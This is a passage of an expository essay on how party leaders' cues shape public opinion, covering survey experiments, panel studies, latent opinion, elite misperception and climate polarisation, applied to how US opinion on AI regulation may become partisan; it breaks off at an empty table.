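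Many Republicans followed Trump in both directions. Those most likely to do so were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics, and people who called themselves conservative. The result for people who knew little about politics fits the receive-accept-sample model, in which such people are easy to persuade once a message reaches them. The experiment comes close to testing how people respond when a leader reverses position, except that different people saw the two positions.

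In October 2025 the polling firm Public First ran an experiment for POLITICO using hypothetical bills. Newsmax (2025) reports that 2,051 US adults saw pairs of bills whose descriptions left out the policy itself and gave only measurable effects, such as a change in taxes, jobs or grocery prices, and who supported or opposed each bill. Seb Wride of Public First explained that once a politician has announced a real policy, pollsters often can't separate support for the policy from support for the politician.

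In a poll reported in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025), the typical Trump voter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump supported, but only $27 if Republican lawmakers supported it without him. Kamala Harris's 2024 voters would accept $61 for a bill that Democrats supported, and would support a Trump-approved bill only if it cut their taxes by at least $33. They would also give up more than 1,000 jobs in their state if the bill that created those jobs had Trump's support.

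Newsmax presents this as evidence that Republicans are almost twice as willing to pay as Democrats. It seems to have compared the $65 with the $33, but the $33 is the amount needed to overcome an out-party cue. The figures for supporting one's own side are practically the same, at $65 and $61. Trump's name, however, was worth more than twice as much to his voters as the backing of other Republicans.

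The dollar amounts need some care. Suppose an endorsement raises support for a bill by $b$ points and each extra dollar of monthly tax lowers it by $c$ points. The two cancel when the tax reaches

$$T^{*} = \frac{b}{c}$$

A large $T^{*}$ can mean that the endorsement matters a great deal, or that participants don't much mind a tax they will never have to pay. The bills also had no substance, so participants could judge them only by the effects and the names, and cues should work best under those conditions. POLITICO's Jessica Piper also warned against reading the result as unlimited loyalty, writing that Trump's supporters "also have a breaking point" (quoted in Raw Story's *Trump voters reach ‘breaking point’ as prices continue to soar*).

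An endorsement can also lose a candidate votes. POLITICO later tested endorsements of candidates and found that support from many prominent politicians and interest groups could produce a backlash much larger than the gain, according to Political Wire's *Trump’s Endorsement Can Backfire in Swing Districts* (2026). An advocate who recruits a partisan leader to support an AI policy faces the same risk, although people may react differently to a policy than to a candidate.

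### Arguments against a leader's cue

In most of these experiments, people heard party leaders' positions but no serious argument against those positions. In a 2023 study, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested leaders' positions and opposing arguments together. They wrote or collected 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues and showed them to 4,531 American partisans. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message.

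The question was whether knowing the leader's position would stop people from being persuaded by the argument. Suppose 40% of Republicans support the AI licence. A good argument alone raises support to 45%, and news that Trump opposes the licence, without the argument, lowers it to 30%. If the argument is still as persuasive after Republicans learn Trump's position, support among those who receive both should be about 35%. If his opposition makes them disregard the argument, support should stay near 30%.

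Leaders' cues moved opinion, often more than the arguments did. But people were about as receptive to the arguments when their leader disagreed as when they heard nothing from him.

This is evidence against the resistance axiom, which holds that people reject a message once they can see that it conflicts with their loyalties. The participants could see the conflict and still didn't reject the message. Across a whole population, the outcome might still look like resistance. In the example above, support among Republicans who hear both the argument and Trump's position falls by 5 points, from 40% to 35%, and a pollster might conclude that the argument had no effect. In fact the argument raised their support, but Trump's position lowered it by more. If most apparent resistance arises this way, the receive-accept-sample model may predict the right pattern for partly the wrong reason.

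This also affects whether advocates should try to persuade voters whose leader has come out against them. If leaders' cues blocked arguments, the effort would be wasted. If the effects of cues and arguments add up, an argument shifts opinion about as much after the leader speaks as before, though it may no longer be enough to produce a majority.

### What a survey experiment leaves out

A real announcement can move opinion much less than the same cue does in a survey experiment, where everyone hears the cue, knows whose it is, and answers a question about it within minutes. Suppose a cue moves Republicans by 12 points in an experiment, but after a real announcement only 40% of them learn where the leader stands, and half the effect has worn off by the time a pollster calls. Opinion among Republicans would then move by $12 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 2.4$ points, which most polls couldn't distinguish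 from noise.

Most experimenters never check how much of a cue's effect wears off. *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* notes that earlier work had left it unclear whether the effects last beyond the survey at all, and that finding out would help explain how cues work. An effect that vanished overnight would fit Zaller's idea that people answer from whatever they have thought about most recently. One that lasted for weeks would suggest that the cue had changed what people believed about the policy.

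Experiments also usually present a cue without any competing messages. Outside a survey, a Republican who hears that Trump opposes a slowdown in AI will probably also hear, at some point, that the heads of AI companies want one.

The problems described so far make experiments exaggerate the effect of cues, but *pretreatment* makes them understate it. Political scientists use this term when participants already know where their leaders stand. Suppose 60% of Republicans know Trump's position on the licence before the experiment begins, and that learning it shifted their opinion by 12 points. When the researcher tells half the sample his position, only 40% of the Republicans she tells learn anything new. If they also shift by 12 points, she finds an effect of 4.8 points, although the cue had already moved Republican opinion as a whole by 7.2 points over the preceding months. If everyone already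 knew, she would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that party leaders had no influence. Pretreatment will become a bigger problem for experiments on AI as leaders' positions become better known.

Cohen avoided pretreatment by inventing a policy, and Barber and Pope did so at least partly by choosing issues on which Trump had taken both sides. The drawback is that both situations are unusual. Real parties almost never vote 95% in favour of something that contradicts what they stand for, and few leaders contradict themselves as freely as Trump.

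### When real parties change their minds

The best answer to these objections comes from cases where parties actually changed their positions while researchers were tracking the same voters over time. Such cases are rare, and the clearest are from Denmark.

Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard were running a panel survey when a Danish party suddenly reversed its position on two major welfare issues, and they interviewed the same people five times around the reversals. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), they reported that the party's supporters changed their opinions immediately and substantially, including many who had previously held the opposite view. The researchers did not require anyone to read anything, and the supporters were also exposed to the other parties' usual arguments.

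Parties also seem to influence beliefs about facts. In an earlier paper, the same two researchers found that when a Danish party changed how it described the national budget deficit, its supporters' view of how serious the problem was changed along with it. For AI, this influence on factual beliefs may matter more than influence on opinion about any particular law, because so much of the dispute is about facts that ordinary people can't check, such as how capable the systems will become and how likely they are to escape control.

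In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Němčok, Wass and Vesa used two structural welfare reforms in Finland as a natural experiment. They also found that voters' policy preferences shifted in response to what their own parties had done. They connect this to the puzzle of why parties that cut welfare programmes often lose few votes, even though people generally like the programmes. Perhaps some of these parties' voters come to support the cuts.

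These studies are somewhat less precise than experiments. A party that reverses its position also explains why, and newspapers report the reasons, so its supporters may have found the new arguments convincing. Comparing supporters with other parties' voters, who could hear the same reasons, helps but doesn't rule this out, because people listen more readily to a party they like. Danish and Finnish voters also choose among many parties, while an American who disagrees with her party has only one serious alternative, which could make her more willing either to adopt its position or to disagree and stay.

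### Divided or merely uninformed

Even in good experiments, cue effects range from almost nothing to as large as those Cohen found, partly because researchers study different issues. In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, Tappin (2023) estimated how much this matters by reanalysing older data and running a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. He used the same method for every issue so that he could isolate how much the effect varied by issue. He concluded that the choice of issue could produce variation between a third and two-thirds as large as the variation among published studies.

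Applying an estimate of a cue's effect from welfare policy to AI policy is risky. Applying one from one AI policy to another is nearly as risky, since a rule about deepfakes and a limit on training large models may differ as much as welfare and taxes do.

In a 2017 article on opinion about international affairs, Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders argued that which cues matter on an issue depends on what people already think and know about it. If Democrats and Republicans are already divided, people mainly want to know which side their party is on, and party cues dominate. If people in both parties know little about the issue, an expert with no party label can inform them all, and expert cues can move opinion at least as much as a politician's.

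This result and the tax experiment's finding that party cues were weakest where the ideological sides were clear can both be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Guisinger and Saunders compared the influence of different sources on a given issue, while the tax researchers compared a party's influence across policies. On abortion, for example, most people have made up their minds, so a party cue may move opinion little and an expert cue even less. On an obscure question, both may move it a lot.

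The American public looks more uninformed than divided on the general question of whether AI is moving too fast or needs regulation. Almost half had heard only a little about AI in early 2026, voters in both parties favoured regulation, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state laws. By Guisinger and Saunders' reasoning, a scientist's warning could then persuade voters in both parties. The public already looks divided on some narrower questions. By May 2026, Democrats and Republicans disagreed about whether to coordinate with other countries, so a scientist who took a side on that question might sound like a supporter of one party. An uninformed public can also become divided, so an experiment on AI done before party leaders take clear positions may be a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

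*Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* reports a survey that first asked people how important various issues were to them and later showed them party cues. The cues moved people less on the issues they considered important, especially when the party took a position that went against its usual ideology. In a July poll, only 4% of US voters named AI as the first or second most important issue facing the country (Puck, 2026). The other 96% may have little of this resistance to cues about AI, though the poll asked about the country's priorities, and a person can care a good deal about an issue that isn't in her top two. Neither party has much of a usual ideology on AI yet either, so few positions would seem to its supporters to contradict it.

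People who know little about an issue can still lean one way on it. *Poll: Trump’s endorsement could hurt battleground Republicans*, a brief second-hand summary of POLITICO's test of candidate endorsements, mentions that voters reacted badly to support from groups that want looser AI regulation, and that support for stronger regulation could help a candidate. The summary is too thin to support precise claims, but it suggests that a leader who wanted looser rules would have to overcome voters' existing leaning against them.

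A cue may win support for a bill, but it is less certain to change people's unease about AI. In some survey experiments, politicians' endorsements modestly raised their supporters' approval of a particular proposal but didn't pull their underlying preferences toward it. How far the proposal departed from those preferences mattered more than who endorsed it. On that evidence, Trump might win Republicans over to a bill that loosened AI rules a little but leave them just as uneasy about AI.

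## When leaders follow the public

In an experiment, the researcher makes sure that the leader speaks first. Nobody controls the order in ordinary politics, so when leaders and voters agree, the voters may have adopted the leader's position, chosen a leader who already shared theirs, or pressured the leader into adopting it.

### Which changes first, the opinion or the vote?

A survey from the 1948 presidential election shows how hard it can be to tell whether leaders are following the public or leading it. Harry Truman had opposed a new law restricting labour unions, and his opponent, Thomas Dewey, had supported it. That October, about 60% of people who thought unions were doing a fine job planned to vote for Truman, compared with less than 30% of those who thought the country would be better off without unions. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues, who ran the survey, concluded that Truman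 had won by drawing attention back to the economic concerns that had built his party's majority in the 1930s.

The political scientist Gabriel Lenz points out in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that the numbers would look the same if nobody had started with a view on unions. People who liked Truman because the economy was growing could have later adopted his position on unions, and Dewey's supporters could have adopted Dewey's.

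To separate the two explanations, Lenz used panel surveys, as the Danish researchers did, and chose periods when wars, disasters or campaigns had disrupted politics. The most useful cases are voters who start out disagreeing with their candidate. Suppose a woman says in March that she favours a licence for AI developers but plans to vote for a candidate who opposes it. The campaign comes to focus on the licence, and by October she knows his position. She should then abandon him if she votes on policy, or stop supporting the licence if she follows his lead. Either way, a survey taken only in October would find that she agrees with her candidate.

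Lenz studied American presidential elections between 1948 and 2008, along with elections in Britain and the Netherlands. The issues included Social Security, health care reform and defence. One chapter covers the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which is probably his closest case to AI.

Voters rarely switched their support to the politician who agreed with them, even when an issue had just become prominent and they knew where the candidates stood. More often they came to like a politician for other reasons and then adopted his policy, sometimes knowing little about his general ideology. They did respond to performance, such as economic growth or victory in war, and to signs of honesty. Voters therefore have some indirect influence over policy, because they can remove a leader whose policies turn out badly.

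*Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz 2009) had already shown how researchers could mistake voters following politicians for voters leading them. When the news covers an issue heavily, people's opinions on it tend to match their votes more closely. Many researchers had concluded that coverage makes voters give the issue more weight, an effect they call priming. Lenz reanalysed four such cases with panel data and found little priming. Instead, the coverage taught some people where their party or candidate stood, and they often adopted that position.

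Matthews (2017) objects that Lenz largely left out people who, in at least one interview, didn't name a major party they would vote for. This omission could matter a good deal because undecided voters are the most likely to choose a candidate on policy. When these people were included, Matthews found clear evidence of priming in six national elections.

Both views could be right, but about different opinions. Michael Tesler, in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (2014), argues that when an issue gets attention, people give more weight to attitudes they hold firmly but change the ones they hold loosely. A voter's view on AI licensing is probably held loosely enough to change, while a long-standing distrust of technology companies may not be.

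Lenz's method has another limitation, which he partly acknowledges. In *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a university press release about the book, he says that some voters do care deeply about policy but seem to decide how to vote before campaigns begin. If the first interview comes after that decision, these voters already agree with their candidate, and the panel can't show how they came to agree.

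### What Zaller takes back

Zaller regards Lenz's work as perhaps the strongest evidence yet that presidents and candidates can lead their supporters on major issues. He also thinks it does more than any other recent research to reduce the importance of his own book. Zaller notes that in Lenz's cases, people who adopted their party's position during a campaign did not base their votes on it in that election.

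Zaller keeps the receive-accept-sample model, but he now thinks it explains only the part of public opinion that consists of survey answers induced by elites, and that his book overstated their importance. He suggests that *Nature and Origins of Ideological Opinion* would have been a better title.

In his revised account, many people join a party because of one issue, a group they belong to or a group they dislike. They then go along with the rest of the party's programme to have allies on what they care about. A Republican who tells a pollster that she agrees with Trump on AI may only mean that she tolerates his position. If so, her answer is a poor guide to whether she would punish a senator who broke with him.

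Zaller also withdraws much of the book's account of where leaders get their positions. In the book's parable of an imaginary country, Purple Land, scientifically minded experts work out good policies and the parties spread them. He now gives a larger role to interest groups, political intellectuals and activists. On abortion, feminists fought their way into the Democratic Party despite resistance from union leaders and some civil-rights leaders, and religious conservatives later did much the same among Republicans. So party leaders were following an organised and determined part of the public, but not necessarily the majority.

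Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman followed the same people through the 1990s, after the parties had taken sides on abortion. They found that well-informed partisans who did not consider the issue important tended to adopt their party's view. Among those who did consider it important, some changed their view and others changed their party. Less informed partisans showed no systematic change.

### Opinions that polls miss

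The political scientist V. O. Key introduced the idea of *latent opinion* in 1961, meaning a view that surveys may not show but that people would voice if leaders went against it or an event provoked it. Key thought politicians worry less about today's poll than about what voters will think at the next election, after a policy has had its effects and the other party has attacked it as hard as it can.

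Zaller's main example is Vietnam. He presents evidence that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson both expected American involvement to fail. But Democrats had already suffered from the perception that they had lost China to communism. Kennedy told a friendly journalist in 1963 that the United States had no prospect of staying in Vietnam, but that he couldn't give it up to the communists and still win re-election. Polls at the time showed no deep public commitment to Vietnam and suggested that Americans didn't want to go to war there. Congress later passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution for Johnson almost unanimously, and the public rallied behind it much as the model predicts. The public was following leaders who had chosen their position partly out of fear of the public.

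Something similar happened before the Iraq War. In September 2002, Gallup found that 79% of Americans favoured an invasion if other countries took part, but only 38% did if the United States had to invade alone. Several leading Democratic senators wanted to wait for the United Nations, and the public appeared to agree with them. Yet three of them, Tom Daschle, John Kerry and Joe Biden, eventually supported President Bush's resolution, which authorised unilateral force. A party strategist told the *Washington Post* that every House Democrat in a difficult race planned to vote for it. Zaller argues that these politicians expected voters to punish them for weakness once Republicans attacked, regardless of the polls. Many Democrats still voted against the resolution, including 61% of those in the House.

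Polls can miss latent opinion even when people answer honestly, because people don't know how they would react to a situation they have never faced. In 1988, 18% of Americans favoured sending troops to defend Saudi Arabia if Iran attacked it. Less than two years later, after Iraq had invaded neighbouring Kuwait, more than 75% favoured sending troops to defend Saudi Arabia from Iraq. Similarly, a senator can't learn from a poll taken in a quiet month how voters would treat her if she blocked an AI safety law and a serious accident followed. Republican politicians who broke with Trump on AI may have been trying to anticipate that kind of reaction.

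Anticipation also distorts measurements of cue effects. If leaders avoid positions that they expect their supporters to reject, researchers who study real events mostly see the cues that work. Say there are ten positions that a leader would like to take. Four would move his supporters by 12 points each and the other six by only 2. If he takes just the four, researchers will observe an average effect of 12 points, when the average over all ten is

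$$\frac{4 \times 12 + 6 \times 2}{10} = 6$$

The Danish party reversals have this problem too, since a party is more likely to reverse its position when it expects its voters to accept the change. Experiments avoid this bias, but they often assign parties positions that real parties almost never take, as Cohen's did.

Latent opinion is a weak explanation because it can account for almost anything a politician does. Kennedy never tried to persuade Americans to accept the loss of Vietnam, so nobody knows whether he would have failed. Zaller recommends looking at how voters have behaved in similar cases, but admits that this can also mislead. Evidence of what politicians privately believed, like Kennedy's remark, shows that they were anticipating public opinion, but not that they judged it correctly.

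### Leaders often misjudge the public

*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared what American foreign policy elites thought the public believed with what the public actually believed. It used seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 elites, 13,687 members of the public and 24 questions. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. In 2018, for example, opinion leaders underestimated public support for an active American role in the world (Duck of Minerva, *Why Do Opinion Leaders Misjudge Public Attitudes*, 2019).

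People who guess what others think can start from their own opinion (projection) or from an image of the group (stereotyping). Kertzer and colleagues use a model that combines the two:

$$Y = D \times E + (1 - D) \times S + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the guess, $E$ is the guesser's own opinion, $S$ is her stereotype of the group, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. $D$ is how similar she thinks the group is to her, on a scale from 0 to 1.

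Take an official whose own support for an international agreement on AI is 80 out of 100, and who imagines typical public support at 30. If she thinks ordinary people are very unlike her and $D$ is 0.2, she will guess 40. If she thinks they are much like her and $D$ is 0.9, she will guess 75. Should the true figure be 60, she is wrong both times, but in opposite directions. (The numbers are invented.)

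Earlier research on domestic politics found a good deal of projection. It also found that American elites, especially Republicans, think the public is more conservative than it is, perhaps because they hear so much from corporate lobbyists and unusually active constituents. In foreign policy, Kertzer and colleagues found that stereotyping outweighed projection. Politicians could misjudge public opinion on AI in either direction. Those who hear mainly from AI companies might think voters are relaxed about it, while those who see the public as easily frightened by new technology might overestimate its hostility.

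These errors weaken the claim that leaders simply follow the public, because a leader can follow only his own estimate of public opinion. Acting on such an error can also conceal it. If a president wrongly believes that his voters oppose an AI treaty and comes out against it, some of those voters will adopt his position. The next poll will then make him look like a good judge of opinion, even though he changed their views.

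In partial defence of the elites, the surveys compare their guesses with what people tell pollsters now, while a politician may care more about what voters will think after a policy has cost money or led to deaths. Barack Obama recalls his chief of staff opposing intervention in Libya on the grounds that voters hadn't punished the party in the midterms for doing too little in the Middle East. That could be a sound forecast even if most Americans told pollsters they favoured an active role abroad. Most of the elites in the paired surveys had also never needed to win an election. But in a related experiment, Kertzer and colleagues found that both elected and unelected elites underestimated how far the public would respond to cues from international organisations, and were further off than members of the public who made the same estimate.

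### Publics that go their own way

If leaders often misread the public, some of their cues should fail, and Hochschild's typology includes such failures. She sorts cases by whether the public followed reasonably united elites and whether it should have. Her examples of issues on which the public should have followed but did not are global warming and creationism. She thinks the public was right not to follow in two other cases, its support for President Clinton during the Lewinsky scandal and the origin of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement.

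The Clinton case is weaker evidence than it seems, because most Democrats in Congress voted against impeaching him, so his supporters had party leaders to follow. The 2014 war in Gaza is a clearer example. Prominent Democrats and Republicans both defended Israel, and the Senate unanimously blamed Hamas for the conflict. If the mainstream effect held, attentive supporters of both parties should have moved together. But in a Pew poll, 60% of Republicans blamed Hamas for the violence, while 29% of Democrats blamed Hamas and 26% blamed Israel.

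Kertzer and Zeitzoff argue in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* that people rely on their own general beliefs and on each other as well as on party leaders. They ran five experiments with about 4,500 American adults between 2014 and 2016. According to the Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, participants read a made-up newspaper article about a policy, such as a larger military presence in Asia. The researchers varied whether politicians in Washington supported the policy and whether other people taking the survey did.

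Cues from other people shifted opinion at least as much as cues from politicians, and did so more consistently. Participants who learned that most others supported or opposed a policy moved towards that view. The effect of politicians' positions varied greatly from issue to issue, and Trump voters and people with little trust in government cared less about them. Participants' general attitudes to military force and American leadership mattered more than either kind of cue.

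If this carries over to AI, a headline that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly could raise that figure even if no leader takes a position. But a survey percentage may not influence people the way a conversation with a neighbour does, and most people learn about polls from journalists, who decide which ones to report. The neighbour's opinion may also have come from a politician.

Santoro, Assaf and colleagues, in *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion* (2021), tested whether messages spread that way. They gave 358 students from thirty student organisations arguments for either government or private investment in space. Over ten rounds, the students also saw how three friends from their organisation were answering. The arguments influenced the students who read them, but there was no sign that they influenced those students' friends.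 Few students changed their minds much, though, so their friends had little change to notice. The result doesn't contradict Kertzer and Zeitzoff, who tested a different question, whether people care what others think.

### When both react to the same event

Leaders and the public can also change their views at the same time without either influencing the other. Around the time of the Iraq invasion in March 2003, between two-thirds and nine-tenths of Americans believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By July nobody had found any, and two-fifths of Americans said that the Bush administration had deliberately misled them. Political leaders were also more clearly divided by then, and Hochschild allows that people may have been responding to that division. But the failure to find weapons could have changed the minds of leaders and voters separately.

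An AI accident would create the same difficulty. If senators condemn the company within days and a poll a month later shows more public concern, the senators may have raised that concern, or they may have spoken because they expected it to rise. Both the senators and the public may also have been reacting to news of the accident. These three explanations lead to different predictions, though real cases will often combine them.

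| What researchers would compare | Leaders moved the public | Leaders followed or anticipated the public | Both reacted to the accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concern after the accident but before leaders speak | Little change | Already high, or leaders expect it to rise | Rises |
| Concern after leaders speak | Moves toward the leader among his supporters | Little change due to the speech | Little change due to the speech |
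| People who heard about the accident but not the leaders | Less concerned than people who heard both | About as concerned as people who heard both | About as concerned as people who heard both |
| Politicians who speak first | No particular link to their view of voters | Those who think their voters are or will be worried | Those who know most about the accident |

To fill in the first three rows, researchers would need a panel that was already running when the accident happened, with interviews every week or two. Longer intervals would leave the same doubt about timing as Zaller's Vietnam surveys did. The researchers would also have to ask people what they had heard and from whom.

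To detect anticipation, researchers would need to survey politicians or their staff regularly, before they take positions, because timing alone won't reveal it. Few politicians will admit to guessing what voters want, but they might estimate what share of their voters thinks AI is moving too fast, and how that share would change after an accident. If those estimates predicted who later called for regulation, even after allowing for the politicians' own views of AI, that would be good evidence that leaders were responding to their estimates of public opinion. Comparing the estimates with polls taken before and after an accident would show whether they were accurate.

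## How a technical risk becomes a party issue

Before the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, Democrats and Republicans held similar beliefs about climate change. By 2000, Gallup found a 14-point partisan gap in the share who worried about it a great deal, and by 2017 the gap was 49 points. These figures come from *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, a Breakthrough Institute essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula. Climate change is a useful comparison for AI because polls and news archives cover its whole shift from a question that mostly interested scientists to one that divides voters by party.

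### What moved concern about the climate

Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys from six polling organisations into a quarterly index of American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. The index is roughly the percentage of people who saw climate change as a serious threat. According to *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are by climate* (2012), a university press release about their study, the index stayed between about 41 and 45 until 2005, climbed to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007, and fell below 45 by the end of 2008. It rose again in the spring of 2009, while the House of Representatives was debating a climate bill, and then dropped back. Gallup's single question shows the same rise and fall, with the share who worried a great deal going from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010, according to The Journalist's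 Resource.

The three researchers compared the index with extreme weather, scientific publications, media coverage, the work of advocacy groups, and what politicians said and did, which they measured by counting press statements, hearings and votes in Congress. They also controlled for the economy, war deaths and the price of oil.

Politicians had the largest effect on public concern about climate change, and the economy had the second largest. Concern peaked when Republican senators such as John McCain were working with Democrats on climate legislation, and it fell as Republicans in Congress voted against environmental bills more often. Media coverage also affected concern, but the amount of coverage mostly depended on what politicians and advocates were saying. Brulle and Jenkins (2012), in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, add that droughts, hurricanes,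 heat waves, floods and routine scientific papers had no effect. Major scientific reports had a slight effect. Among advocacy efforts, only *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary with former Democratic vice president Al Gore, raised concern strongly, and it did so for about a year.

Nine years contain only 36 quarters, which makes it hard to separate so many influences, especially when several changed together. In 2008, for example, unemployment rose while Republican opposition hardened. Members of Congress may also have noticed that voters who feared for their jobs cared less about the climate, and cast their own votes accordingly. In *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, Carmichael and Brulle later extended the analysis to 2013 and found that elite cues still mattered, but that the weather did too. Because a few more years of data reversed the finding on weather, the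 size of any one effect is uncertain, though politicians' influence appears in both analyses.

### Climate change and evolution

An index of the whole public can't show who changed their minds. If party cues caused the changes, people who follow politics should have changed their views the most, and only on questions where party leaders were sending cues.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested this by comparing climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives disagree with the scientific consensus. The more political news conservatives took in, the more they doubted climate change, but their news consumption was unrelated to their doubts about evolution.

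Tesler also compared periods and countries in which people had heard different messages. In the 1990s, before journalists presented climate change as a party issue, politically attentive American conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. This is close to the reversal test, since conservatives' general values presumably changed much less than the messages did. The United States was the only country he studied where political interest predicted both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

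His survey experiment likewise suggested that Americans would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would not change doubts about evolution.

Another possible reason for the pattern among attentive people is that educated people are better at finding arguments for what they already want to believe. The Monkey Cage's *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (2011) published earlier graphs by Tesler in which better-educated liberals and conservatives were further apart on global warming than less educated ones. But skill at finding arguments wouldn't explain why attentive conservatives used to trust climate scientists more than liberals did, or why the full pattern appears only in the United States.

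Tesler shows that political leaders have little to do with people's doubts about evolution. That finding is narrower than his title may suggest, because religious leaders are elites too, and a person can learn to doubt evolution in church without watching the news.

### When the wrong person gives the warning

Many activists and scholars blame climate scepticism on a campaign by conservative think tanks and the fossil fuel industry. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made the best-known version of that argument in *Merchants of Doubt*. Merkley and Stecula accept that the campaign may have influenced Republican politicians, but they doubt that much of it reached the public. In the news coverage they studied, from 1984 to 2014, people who denied climate change appeared in no more than a quarter of articles.

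Republicans were hearing about climate change from Democratic politicians much more often than from Republican ones. At times Democratic politicians appeared in more than half of climate stories, and since the 1990s at least 90% of their messages had supported climate science or action. Republican politicians recently appeared in less than 10% of stories, and during George W. Bush's presidency fewer than 20% of their messages cast doubt on the science. In 2007, more than half of the climate stories on Fox News mentioned Gore. Around the time his film came out, 75% of Republicans had an unfavourable opinion of him.

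*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 polls with an automated analysis of news content and an experiment on 3,000 people. Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democratic politicians featured more in climate coverage. In the experiment, Republicans who learned that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science reported more sceptical views.

A warning might make someone less worried because of who gives it. Suppose a Republican with no firm view of the climate saw Gore on television in 2006. She can't check the science, but she knows that Gore generally wants more regulation than she does, so she may suspect that he is exaggerating the danger to get it. That is a fairly sensible inference from what she knows. She may also not want to be on the same side as people who admire him. Either way, she doesn't need a Republican to tell her what to think.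 Berinsky made the same argument about Democrats and the Iraq War.

This reaction against the messenger is stronger than resistance in the receive-accept-sample model, because it moves a person further from the messenger's position instead of leaving her opinion unchanged.

An invented example shows how easily a poll can hide such a backlash. Suppose 60% of each party hears a warning, and that it raises concern by 10 points among the Democrats who hear it and lowers it by 6 among the Republicans. Concern rises by 6 points among all Democrats and falls by 3.6 among all Republicans. If the parties are equally large, average concern rises by

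$$\frac{6 - 3.6}{2} = 1.2 \text{ points}$$

while the partisan gap widens by 9.6. A pollster who reported only the average would conclude that the warning had done a little good.

That may be why Brulle and his colleagues found that Democratic statements raised national concern, while Merkley and Stecula found that Democratic cues were associated with more Republican scepticism. Gore could have raised concern nationally while making Republicans more sceptical.

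Merkley and Stecula go further in their essay and call Democratic signals the most likely explanation for Republican climate denial. Their evidence for this is weaker, because Democrats talk most about the climate when a bill is close to a vote, which is also when the bill's opponents campaign hardest. *Competing Media Stories and U.S. Public Opinion on Climate Change*, a brief from the Scholars Strategy Network, offers a different explanation, that loyal Fox viewers heard little about the subject until 2007 and then heard that it was a hoax. Merkley and Stecula agree that Fox was much more likely than other outlets to dispute the science. The experiment shows that a Democratic cue can increase scepticism, but not how much of the 49-point gap came from such cues. Some of that gap presumably came from Democrats following their own leaders.

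Other experiments suggest that the source of an appeal matters. Zhou (2016) found that, compared with a control group, Republicans who saw appeals for climate action were more opposed to government action, less likely to act themselves and more certain of their views. These effects were two to three times as large among the third of Republicans most interested in politics. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications About Climate*, attributed messages to leaders of either party, military officials or climate scientists. The messages could be more effective when they came from Republican leaders or the military.

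Backlash is probably not the usual response to an argument, though. In the experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, partisans remained receptive to arguments that their own leader rejected. Republicans had heard the parties argue about the climate for years before Zhou's experiment, and many would have recognised an appeal for climate action as coming from the other side. People who have not yet learned which party a warning is associated with have less reason to react against it.

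### Nuclear power and genetically modified food

Some technologies frighten people without prompting from either party. American opposition to new nuclear plants grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Genetically modified food also makes many Americans uneasy, though it has never become a major fight between the parties. Merkley and Stecula warn that new labelling laws could turn it into one.

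Experts who agreed with the scientific consensus appeared less often in news coverage of modified food and nuclear power than in coverage of climate change. According to the essay, almost 60% of relevant stories on climate change carried messages from such experts, compared with roughly 30% for modified food and less than 10% for nuclear power. When a story featured an expert, another expert contradicted the consensus in roughly 40% of cases for food and nuclear power but only 17% for climate change.

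Americans divided by party over climate change even though they heard experts agree about it. Disputes over genetically modified food were more visible but produced no comparable party divide. Expert agreement does not seem to keep an issue out of party politics once politicians have taken sides.

These figures describe news stories and don't show what caused public unease. Reporters may have quoted more critics of nuclear power because readers were already afraid of it. The critics were also often elites themselves. Mark Lynas was a well-known opponent of genetically modified food before he became an advocate for it. In a 2019 experiment, people who saw both his old argument and his new one became more favourable to modified food than people who saw only a scientific argument. Cases like these are evidence against the idea that public concern needs a party cue, but much weaker evidence against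 elite influence in general.

A reactor accident also differs from the hurricanes and heat waves that left Brulle's index unchanged, because people don't need a scientist or politician to tell them that a damaged reactor caused the danger. They can disagree about whether climate change caused a particular storm. AI's role in an accident could be either obvious or disputed.

### Four ways AI can become a party issue

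American politicians began making laws about AI before most of them had a party position to follow. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies state legislatures from 2019 to 2022 and identifies four *partisan triggers*, features of a policy debate that can connect a new subject to an old party dispute. The triggers are the definition of the problem, the policy tool that legislators propose, the stakeholders who take part, and the policy area where the issue ends up.

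In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. The table gives some of the results.

| What legislators said | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
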